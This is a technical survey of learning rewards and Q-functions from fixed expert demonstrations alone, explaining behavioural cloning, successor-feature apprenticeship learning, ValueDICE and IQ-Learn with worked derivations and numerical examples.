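# Learning Rewards and Q-Functions from Expert Demonstrations Alone

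## What does a learner have, and lack, when it gets only expert demonstrations?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from records of an expert making them. The expert may be a doctor adjusting a drug, a driver, or another program. In *strictly batch* imitation learning, the learner receives only a fixed set of these records, called demonstrations. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) named this setting in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*. Their learner sees no reward signal scoring its decisions, does not know how the environment responds to an action, and cannot try anything out.

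Methods for this setting fall into two families. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions directly. The other family first infers a reward, which describes what the expert was trying to achieve, or a Q-function, which describes how much each action is worth in the long run, and then derives its behaviour from that. This extra step is meant to make use of the consequences of the expert's decisions, some of which the demonstrations record.

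### States, actions and values

Both families describe the task as a Markov decision process. The first state is drawn from a fixed distribution $\nu_0$. At each step $t$, the decision-maker is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) applies this model to sepsis in intensive care. The state describes the patient, and the action is a choice about vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody can write down $r$ for this task, and the aim of the study was to find out what clinicians are trying to optimise.

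A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\pi_E$ stands for the expert's policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its face value. The expected return of a policy adds up the discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots\big].$$

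The V-function is the same sum for a start in a given state $s$. The Q-function is the sum for a start in $s$ with a given first action $a$, after which the policy takes over:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\dots\;\big|\;s_0=s\big],$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\dots\;\big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\big].$$

The Bellman equations tie the two together:

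$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

An action thus has an immediate reward, $r$, and a delayed benefit, the value of the state it leads to. A dose that changes little this hour may still have a high Q-value if it makes recovery more likely.

Many inverse methods work with a softened version of these quantities. The decision-maker earns, on top of the reward, a bonus for keeping its choices random, and the size of the bonus is the entropy $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ of the policy in each state it visits. For the best policy under this combined objective, the soft Q-function satisfies

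$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

The policy gives higher probability to actions with higher soft Q-values but does not rule out the others. Two actions with soft Q-values of 2 and 1 get probabilities of about 73% and 27%. An expert who occasionally takes the second-best action therefore no longer contradicts the model. The softening also gives each reward exactly one optimal policy, whereas ordinary Q-values can tie and allow several optimal policies.

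The next definition moves from values to visits. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, normalise it so that the entries sum to 1:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_\pi\big[s_t=s,\,a_t=a\big].$$

Since return is just reward weighted by visits, the imitation gap, the expert's expected return minus the learner's, takes a simple form:

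$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\mu_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

The reward in this formula is the true reward, which the learner does not have access to. If the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, the gap is zero for any reward, so many methods are designed to match occupancies. A zero gap does not imply equal occupancies, because two policies can visit quite different states and collect the same return.

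Much of the theory uses episodes of a fixed length $H$, called the horizon, instead of discounting. $H$ then replaces the $1/(1-\gamma)$ used here, and little else changes.

### Copying actions, or inferring a reward

Write the demonstrations as pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ for $i=1,\dots,N$. Behavioural cloning looks for the policy, within some class $\Pi$ such as the neural networks of a given design, that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. It minimises the negative log-likelihood

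$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

An expert action adds about 0.1 to this loss if the policy gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. This is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as labels. Other classification losses would also work, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the logarithmic loss has better guarantees over long horizons than simply counting wrong actions.

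Jarrett and colleagues write the ideal objective of imitation as disagreement with the expert, averaged over the states that the *learner's* policy reaches. Cloning instead averages over the states that the *expert* reached, because the data contain no others. Once the learner makes a mistake, the two sets of states can diverge, and errors may then compound.

Inverse reinforcement learning proceeds in two stages. It searches for a reward function $R$ under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and then searches for a policy that does well under $R$. Jarrett and colleagues give the first stage in its entropy-regularised form:

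$$\min_R\;\;\psi(R)+\max_\pi\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\mathcal{H}(\pi)\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the highest score any policy can reach under the candidate reward $R$, including the discounted entropy bonus $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$. The last term is the expert's score. The difference is small only if no policy scores much higher than the expert under $R$, and the penalty $\psi(R)$ rules out extreme rewards. The second stage runs standard reinforcement learning on the learned $R$ to find a policy with high return. Some methods merge the stages by learning a Q-function directly, since a soft Q-function determines a policy and, through the Bellman equation, a reward.

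The demonstrations are enough to estimate the last term but not the inner maximum, because the maximum ranges over policies whose trajectories the learner has never seen.

The two approaches also assume different things about the expert. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, good or bad, as long as the class $\Pi$ contains it, an assumption called realizability. Inverse methods need an expert who pursues some reward with reasonable success. Moulin and colleagues object to realizability because human behaviour can change over time, can be irrational and can depend on things that the recorded state leaves out. These traits would also be a problem for inverse methods.

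### What the learner may use

Neighbouring settings differ in what they add to the demonstrations, and results from one often do not carry over to another.

| Setting | Expert demonstrations | Data from other policies | Rewards | Acting in the environment | Asking the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly batch imitation | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Imitation with supplementary data | yes | yes | no | no | no |
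| Offline reinforcement learning with rewards | not required | yes | yes | no | no |
| Imitation with interaction | yes | yes, the learner's own | no | yes | no |
| Imitation with expert queries | yes, including answers on request | yes, the learner's own | no | yes | yes |

A learner can use supplementary data to find out what happens off the expert's path. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (Smith, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) combines a small expert dataset with an exploratory one that has no rewards. Any policy, even a poor one, can generate the exploratory data, provided that it can reach every state and action. In *Value from Observations* (2025), the expert recordings contain states but no actions, so the learner must work out which action leads where from the background data alone.

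Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed dataset, but each transition includes its reward, so the learner can tell good decisions from bad ones even in the logs of a mediocre policy. A strictly batch imitation learner sees no rewards and can only presume that the expert's actions were sensible.

With interaction, the learner can run its own policy and see which states it reaches. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, study a learner with stored demonstrations and a simulator. They show that these can be enough to correct for the shift in states if the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. Otherwise, they see no alternative to querying the expert, as in the DAgger algorithm, which collects the expert's actions at the states the learner's policy visits. Queries are demanding for a human expert, who must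 quickly correct a system that he or she is not steering.

Papers use these names differently. "Offline imitation learning" sometimes covers the first two rows of the table and sometimes only the first. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) use it in the narrow sense. They reserve "inverse reinforcement learning" for learners that can act in the environment or know its dynamics, which would exclude the strict setting. This report uses "inverse reinforcement learning" for any inference of a reward from behaviour, with or without interaction.

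Smith and colleagues also point out a form of interaction that the table does not show. In most earlier work on learning from fixed datasets, researchers chose hyperparameters (the settings of the learning algorithm, such as step sizes) by running candidate policies in the real environment and keeping the best. A hospital could not test policies this way, and a learner in the strict setting has to choose its hyperparameters using held-back demonstrations.

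### Where the strict setting arises

In medicine, the standard example, hospitals hold large records of what clinicians did but cannot try out an untested policy on patients. Lee and colleagues add finance, education and industrial automation, where logs of expert behaviour are plentiful but new data are costly or risky to collect and accurate simulators often do not exist. Driving is similar in some ways. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a precise reward for good driving is hard to design and that experimenting on the road may be ill-advised, but that watching skilled drivers is usually feasible.

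Designers often choose not to give the learner a reward. They could write one by hand, but a badly specified reward can produce behaviour nobody wanted, and many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to specify.

Text is the largest application by volume. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) map language modelling onto imitation learning in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends the token to the text. Training a language model to predict the next token of human writing is then exactly behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers later train the model on chosen examples of good answers, has the same objective (*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, 2026).

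Text differs from the strict setting in one respect, though. Appending a token is a known, deterministic transition, so a language model can produce as many of its own continuations as its developers will pay for. But it has no scores for these continuations and no author to say what he or she would have written instead. Agents that operate a computer terminal are closer to the hospital case. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) treats their training as offline imitation of a stronger teacher model, with the same log-loss over histories of commands and observations. The recorded data doesn't include the terminal's responses to commands the teacher didn't run.

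### Why people hoped to beat cloning

Shuffling the state-action pairs in a set of demonstrations does not change the cloning loss, because the loss is a sum over separate pairs. It does not depend on which state followed which action, or on where the expert's decisions eventually led. Jarrett and colleagues regard this as a waste of precious information, since the states that an expert keeps bringing about are evidence of what the expert is doing. For example, if a clinician's patients tend to move from low blood pressure to normal, that pattern is evidence about the clinician's treatment that no single dose provides.

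Lee and colleagues also hoped that a reward, because it explains why the expert acts, would hold up better than a copied policy in long tasks or slightly changed environments. Viano and colleagues describe a more modest advantage. Experts make many arbitrary choices between actions of equal value. A cloning learner must reproduce how often the expert makes each choice, while a learner that works with values needs only enough information to match the expert's return, which may be much easier to represent.

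One difficulty for these hopes is that a learner trained on expert pairs never observes what happens after a non-expert action, a point *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) makes about language agents. The demonstrations show only the consequences of what the expert chose to do. Cloning can also perform well. Spencer and colleagues found that it gave excellent results on the benchmarks then in common use, provided that the policy class was rich enough.

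### From 2011 to 2026

Early inverse methods required a simulator. Many assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and compared policies by their feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature along a policy's trajectories. They ran each candidate policy to get these totals. Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011) extended the approach to fixed data in *Batch, Off-Policy and Model-Free Apprenticeship Learning*. ("Apprenticeship learning" is an older name for imitation by way of an inferred reward.) They estimated the feature expectations from recorded transitions by temporal-difference learning, which fits each prediction to the next one.

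*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) addressed the related problem of demonstrations that cover only a small part of a large state space. It also needed no model of the environment, but it used trajectories from a uniformly random policy as its reference, which expert demonstrations do not supply.

Eight years later, Lee and colleagues knew of only two inverse methods designed for purely batch data, both from Klein's group and both dependent on linear estimates. They replaced the linear estimates with a neural network and called the setting "truly batch". In 2020, Jarrett and colleagues gave the setting the name this report uses and criticized the whole line of work. They argued that methods built for interaction and then adapted to fixed data must repeatedly estimate how a new policy would perform from records of a different one, which is itself an unsolved problem. They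 proposed instead an energy-based method that learns the policy jointly with a model of the expert's states.

Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, later used the energy-based method to train a tutoring policy on demonstrations. The study compared this policy, in a live course, with one trained by offline reinforcement learning on a much larger historical dataset. Students tutored by the demonstration-trained policy had higher final test scores after adjustment for their starting level, and the tutor overrode their choices less than half as often. The trial shows that a small set of demonstrations can be useful. It does not test reward inference, because the energy-based method learns its policy without an intermediate reward, and the two policies differed in their data as well as their learning method.

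The theory revived in 2024, when Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss suffers less from long horizons than earlier analyses had suggested. Their result assumes realizability, and much of the later work studies what happens without it. Rohatgi and colleagues examined policy classes that do not contain the expert. Moulin and colleagues replaced the assumption about the expert's policy with the assumption that the learner's function class can represent the Q-function of every policy. Viano and colleagues then weakened this, requiring only that the class contain the expert's own Q-function. They found that this is enough for a learner that can query the expert, but in general not for one that has only the demonstrations.

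## How are rewards and Q-functions learned without the environment?

The entropy-regularised objective of inverse reinforcement learning sets a reward against a policy. Flip its sign, scale it by $1-\gamma$ and write its sums over time as averages over occupancy measures, with $\mu_E$ short for the expert's, and it becomes

$$\max_R\;\min_\pi\;\;L(\pi,R)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[R(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[R(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]-\psi(R).$$

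The search over $R$ raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. The search over $\pi$ moves the learner towards high reward. The demonstrations are enough to estimate the average over $\mu_E$ but not the average over $\mu_\pi$, which changes whenever the learner's policy does. A method in the strict setting must either estimate the average over $\mu_\pi$ from the expert's transitions or rewrite the objective so that it no longer contains $\mu_\pi$.

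### Estimating feature expectations from the expert's transitions

The earliest batch methods estimated the average. They kept the linear reward of the simulator-based methods, $R(s,a)=w\cdot f(s,a)$ with features $f$ and weights $w$, so that a policy's return is $w$ times its feature expectations. For a given starting pair these are

$$F^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

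Lee and colleagues build on max-margin apprenticeship learning, which repeats four steps. It estimates the feature expectations of the current candidate policy, searches for small weights $w$ under which the expert outscores the earlier candidates by a margin, computes the best policy for the resulting reward, and adds that policy to the list of candidates. If a candidate's feature expectations match the expert's, the two policies earn the same return under every reward that is linear in the features.

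Each component of $F^\pi$ is a Q-function, namely the one for policy $\pi$ when the reward is a single feature. It therefore satisfies a Bellman equation,

$$F^\pi(s,a)=f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a),\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[F^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

and any technique for estimating Q-functions from logged transitions can estimate feature expectations too. LSTD-μ, the temporal-difference method of *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*, finds the coefficients of a linear $F^\pi$ by solving a system of linear equations. Lee and colleagues call their neural replacement $F_\theta$ the deep successor feature network. ("Successor features" is another name for feature expectations.) They train it on the recorded transitions $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ by minimising

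$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|F_\theta(s_i,a_i)-f(s_i,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_i')}\big[F_\theta(s_i',a')\big]\Big\|^2 .$$

The target includes the network's own prediction at the next state, which is called bootstrapping. The next state comes from the data, but the next action comes from the candidate policy, and expert demonstrations may not cover that action. Suppose the expert always gives a small dose in state $s'$ and the candidate policy gives a large one. The target for the preceding pair then includes $F_\theta(s',\text{large})$. No recorded transition begins with a large dose in $s'$, so no term of the loss corrects that prediction, and any error in it passes back into $F_\theta(s,a)$. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of LSTD-μ to the same gap, which leaves its linear system with too few independent equations. A neural network still returns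 an answer in such a case, but the answer depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Lee and colleagues warn that if the candidate policy is far from the expert's, its data and the expert's may hardly overlap, in which case the updates are heavily biased and the loop may not converge. They therefore start the loop close to the expert. They train a separate network to predict both the expert's action and the next state, then use its action predictions as the initial policy and its hidden layers as the features $f$. This initialisation is a form of behavioural cloning with an added prediction task, and the loop's estimates are reliable only as long as the candidate policies stay near that starting point.

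They also stop training the successor network once its error on held-out transitions is small. These transitions come from the expert too, so a small error shows that the predictions are consistent with each other along the expert's path, but not that the prediction for the large dose is right.

Klein's group had tried to avoid the loop with structured classification inverse reinforcement learning. This method needs only the feature expectations of the expert's policy, which a classifier uses to score actions and predict what the expert will do. But the classifier has to compare the expert's action with the alternatives, so the method still needs feature expectations for actions the expert did not take. Lee and colleagues found that it inherited the problems of the least-squares estimates and depended on a heuristic that was hard to tune.

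### ValueDICE: removing the learner's occupancy

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, rewrote the objective instead. Their method, ValueDICE, looks for the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_E)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_E(s,a)}\Big].$$

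The divergence is zero if the two occupancies are equal and positive otherwise. Minimising it is a reinforcement learning problem with reward $\log(\mu_E/\mu_\pi)$, which is positive for pairs the learner visits less often than the expert does. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an interactive method, estimates this ratio by training a classifier to tell the expert's pairs from the learner's, and needs new trajectories from the learner after every policy update. Some later methods reduced interaction by training the classifier on stored trajectories from earlier policies. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that these methods measure the distance from the expert's occupancy to that of the stored trajectories, which may be far from the current policy's.

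The derivation of ValueDICE starts by replacing the divergence with an optimisation problem, using an identity due to Donsker and Varadhan:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_E)=\min_{x}\;\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

The minimum is over all functions $x$ of state and action, and it occurs at $x^*=\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_E)$, up to a constant. Substituting $x^*$ confirms the identity. The first average becomes the sum of $\mu_\pi$ over all state-action pairs, which is 1, so its logarithm is 0, and the second average is the divergence. The new form doesn't require estimating densities, but it still has an average over $\mu_\pi$.

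Kostrikov and colleagues remove this average with a change of variables. They write $x$ in terms of another function $U$,

$$x(s,a)=U(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a),\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[U(s',a')\big].$$

Every bounded $x$ has this form, because the equation is a Bellman equation: $U$ is the Q-function of $\pi$ when the reward is $x$. Now write out the average of $x$ over the learner's occupancy as a sum over time:

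$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[x(s,a)]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U(s_t,a_t)]-\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})]\Big).$$

The value subtracted at step 0 is the value added at step 1, the value subtracted at step 1 is the value added at step 2, and so on. Only the first value survives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[x(s,a)]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\nu_0,\;a_0\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_0)}\big[U(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

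This is the telescoping identity, named after the way the sum collapses. It replaces an average over everything the learner would do with an average over the states in which it starts. Substituting it into the Donsker–Varadhan form gives the objective of ValueDICE:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_U\;\;\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\Big[e^{\,U(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}[U(s',a')]}\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\nu_0,\;a_0\sim\pi}\big[U(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

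A learner can estimate both terms from demonstrations without running its policy in the environment. For the exponential term, it takes a recorded transition $(s,a,s')$ and draws $a'$ from its own policy. For the start-state term, it takes a recorded initial state and draws the action from its policy.

The method does not learn a reward function either. At the optimum, $U$ is the learner's discounted future sum of $\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_E)$. It is high for actions that lead to pairs the learner visits more often than the expert does, so the updates to $\pi$ favour actions with low $U$. The same objective therefore trains both the value function and the policy.

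The change of variables requires $\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_E)$ to be bounded, as Kostrikov and colleagues state in a footnote. The ratio is infinite at any state-action pair that the learner visits and the expert never does. A policy that gives every action some probability therefore violates the condition whenever the expert rules out an action. In a large state space, most pairs never appear in a finite set of demonstrations, so their recorded frequency is zero.

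The objective also still includes the learner's own actions at $s'$ and $s_0$. As in the successor network's target, $U(s',a')$ is an estimate for a state-action pair that may not occur in the demonstrations.

### ValueDICE in practice

Kostrikov and colleagues treated every state in a trajectory as a possible initial state, because discounting gives the late parts of a trajectory little weight. They argued that in a Markov process an expert should be expert from any state. This change gives the start-state term far more data, and the learner now evaluates $U$ at all demonstrated states, with actions from its own policy.

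They also mixed in a 10% share of transitions that the learner had collected in the environment, because they wanted values of $U$ outside the demonstrations so that the learner could find its way back after a deviation. In an experiment on a ring of states, the demonstrations covered three states, and the learned policy headed back to the expert's part of the ring from all the others. The demonstrations do not show what the two possible moves do elsewhere on the ring, so this information presumably came from the learner's own transitions, which the published algorithm collects as it trains. A strictly batch version of ValueDICE has to drop the mixing, as Chan and van der Schaar did when they later used the method as an offline baseline.

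Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, criticised the objective on other grounds. Training uses small random batches, and the logarithm of a batch average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the full average. If half the data have the value 1 and half the value 9, the true logarithm is $\log 5\approx1.61$, but batches of size one give an average of 1.10. The expectation over $s'$ inside the exponential causes a similar bias. Kostrikov and colleagues knew of both biases and found the biased gradients good enough on their benchmarks. Sun and colleagues also object that the change of variables relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training. According to *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), the assumption is that the samples come strictly from a stationary state-action distribution, and the objective is biased if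 they don't.

### IQ-Learn: one function instead of two

ValueDICE trains a policy to maximise an objective that a value function minimises, and such adversarial training is often unstable. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) searches over Q-functions alone. It starts from the max-min objective $L(\pi,R)$ and replaces the reward with a Q-function.

A policy and a reward together determine a soft Q-function. IQ-Learn uses the map in the opposite direction, which Garg and colleagues call the inverse soft Bellman operator:

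$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

$\mathcal{T}^\pi Q$ is the implied reward, the reward for which $Q$ is the soft Q-function of $\pi$. For a fixed policy the map is one-to-one. With finitely many states and actions, let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs under $\pi$. The definition then reads $R=Q-\gamma P^\pi(Q-\log\pi)$, and solving for $Q$ gives

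$$Q=\log\pi+(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}(R-\log\pi).$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma<1$, so each reward has exactly one Q-function and vice versa. Replacing $R$ with $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q$ in $L(\pi,R)$ therefore loses no information. This result requires knowing $P^\pi$ in full, which the demonstrations do not provide.

The exchange also removes the learner's occupancy. The troublesome term was the average of $R-\log\pi$ over $\mu_\pi$. With the implied reward in place of $R$, and with $a$ drawn from $\pi$, the average of $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is $V^\pi(s)$, so

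$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[V^\pi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')]\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\nu_0}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big].$$

The last step is the telescoping identity again, this time for a function of the state alone.

Garg and colleagues then choose the penalty on the reward to be an average over the expert's pairs, $\psi(R)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[R-\phi(R)]$, for some concave function $\phi$. The penalty has no effect on the reward at pairs that the expert never visits. The $R$ in it cancels the expert's score, and the objective becomes

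$$\mathcal{J}(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')]\big)\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\nu_0}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big].$$

The minimisation over $\pi$ has an exact solution. Let $\pi_Q$ be the softmax policy, which chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. A short calculation shows that

$$V^\pi(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_Q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

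The divergence is never negative, so $V^\pi$ is largest in every state when $\pi=\pi_Q$. Both terms of $\mathcal{J}$ fall as $V^\pi$ rises, provided that $\phi$ never decreases. The minimising policy is thus $\pi_Q$, and its value is $V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Only the search over Q-functions is left:

$$\max_Q\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_Q(s')]\big)\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\nu_0}\big[V_Q(s_0)\big].$$

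This objective is concave in $Q$, so every local maximum is a global maximum. This is because $V_Q$ is convex in $Q$, so subtracting it gives a concave expression, and applying a nondecreasing concave function keeps it concave. The result holds when $Q$ is a table of values, but if a neural network represents $Q$, the objective might not be concave in the network's weights.

With continuous actions, the learner cannot compute the sum in $V_Q$ exactly, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy to stay close to $\pi_Q$. They use the update from soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and show that it always moves the policy towards $\pi_Q$, whereas the adversarial update in ValueDICE can move the policy away in some regions.

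### The offline loss of IQ-Learn

The choice of $\phi$ determines how the method measures the distance between occupancies. Bounding the reward leads to the total variation distance, requiring it to be smooth leads to the Wasserstein distance, and penalising its square leads to the chi-squared divergence. For the squared penalty,

$$\phi(x)=x-\frac{x^2}{4\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means a stronger penalty. The best reward for a given policy is then $2\alpha\,(1-\mu_\pi/\mu_E)$ at every pair the expert visits. It is zero where the learner and the expert go equally often and negative where the learner goes too often.

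This $\phi$ increases only up to $x=2\alpha$, so it does not meet the condition in the proofs above. Garg and colleagues show that the best reward always lies in the range where $\phi$ increases, and that the objective still has a single saddle point, the pair of policy and Q-function that solves the max-min problem. They add that the objective is no longer well-behaved everywhere.

One more change leads to the loss for strictly batch learning. Garg and colleagues noticed that training on the start-state term overfitted the values at the few recorded initial states. The telescoping identity offers a substitute, because it holds for the occupancy measure of any policy $\beta$ and any function $V$ of the state:

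$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_\beta}\big[V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\nu_0}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $\beta$, since every policy starts from the same distribution. A learner that can interact uses its own stored transitions on the left, half and half with the expert's. A strictly batch learner sets $\beta=\pi_E$ and uses the expert's transitions only. The linear part of the objective then simplifies:

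$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V_Q(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[V_Q(s)-\gamma V_Q(s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)\big].$$

The next state has disappeared from it and survives only in the squared penalty. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, the offline loss is

$$\min_Q\;\;-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)\big]+\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_Q(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

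Since $Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)=\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, the first term is the cloning loss. Only the squared term depends on the order of events. Garg and colleagues note that the whole expression has the same form as conservative Q-learning (an offline reinforcement learning method) with all rewards set to zero.

For example, suppose a state has two actions with soft Q-values of 2 and 1, and the expert chose the better one. Then $V_Q(s)\approx2.31$, and the cloning term contributes 0.31. If the next state has the same two Q-values and $\gamma=0.99$, the implied reward is $2-0.99\times2.31\approx-0.29$, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the squared penalty is about 0.04. Adding 10 to both Q-values in the first state but not the next leaves the policy and the cloning term unchanged, but raises the implied reward to 9.71 and the penalty to about 47. This happens because the cloning term depends only on differences between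 Q-values within a state, while the penalty links their overall level to the level in the next state.

Estimates of this penalty from recorded data are biased when transitions are random. A demonstration usually shows only one next state for each state-action pair, so an implementation squares $Q(s,a)-\gamma V_Q(s')$ for that state instead of first averaging over all possible next states. On average, this adds $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V_Q(s')$ to the penalty, so the learner can lower its loss by making the values of possible next states more alike.

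### How exact is the telescoping identity on real data?

The identity is exact for a true occupancy measure, which covers infinitely many steps and averages over all the trajectories a policy might produce. ValueDICE applies it to the learner's occupancy in the derivation, before using any data. The offline version of IQ-Learn also relies on it for the expert's data, which are finite.

For a single recorded trajectory that ends in state $s_T$, the discounted sum collapses to

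$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)=(1-\gamma)\big(V(s_0)-\gamma^T V(s_T)\big).$$

No later term cancels the last value. With $\gamma=0.99$, its weight relative to the initial state is still substantial after 100 steps but negligible after 1,000. If the episode ended at $s_T$, the learner can treat the end as a state that repeats forever and assign it a value, but the choice of value matters. *LS-IQ* (2023) reports that methods with implied rewards often handle these absorbing states incorrectly. If only the recording stopped at $s_T$, the data do not include what happened next.

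Many implementations also draw transitions uniformly, without the weights $\gamma^t$. The plain average over a trajectory is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)=\frac{1}{T}\Big(V(s_0)-\gamma V(s_T)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}V(s_t)\Big).$$

For a long trajectory, this is close to $1-\gamma$ times the average value of all visited states, as if each were an initial state. Kostrikov and colleagues deliberately made that change to ValueDICE, whereas in IQ-Learn it would result from the sampling.

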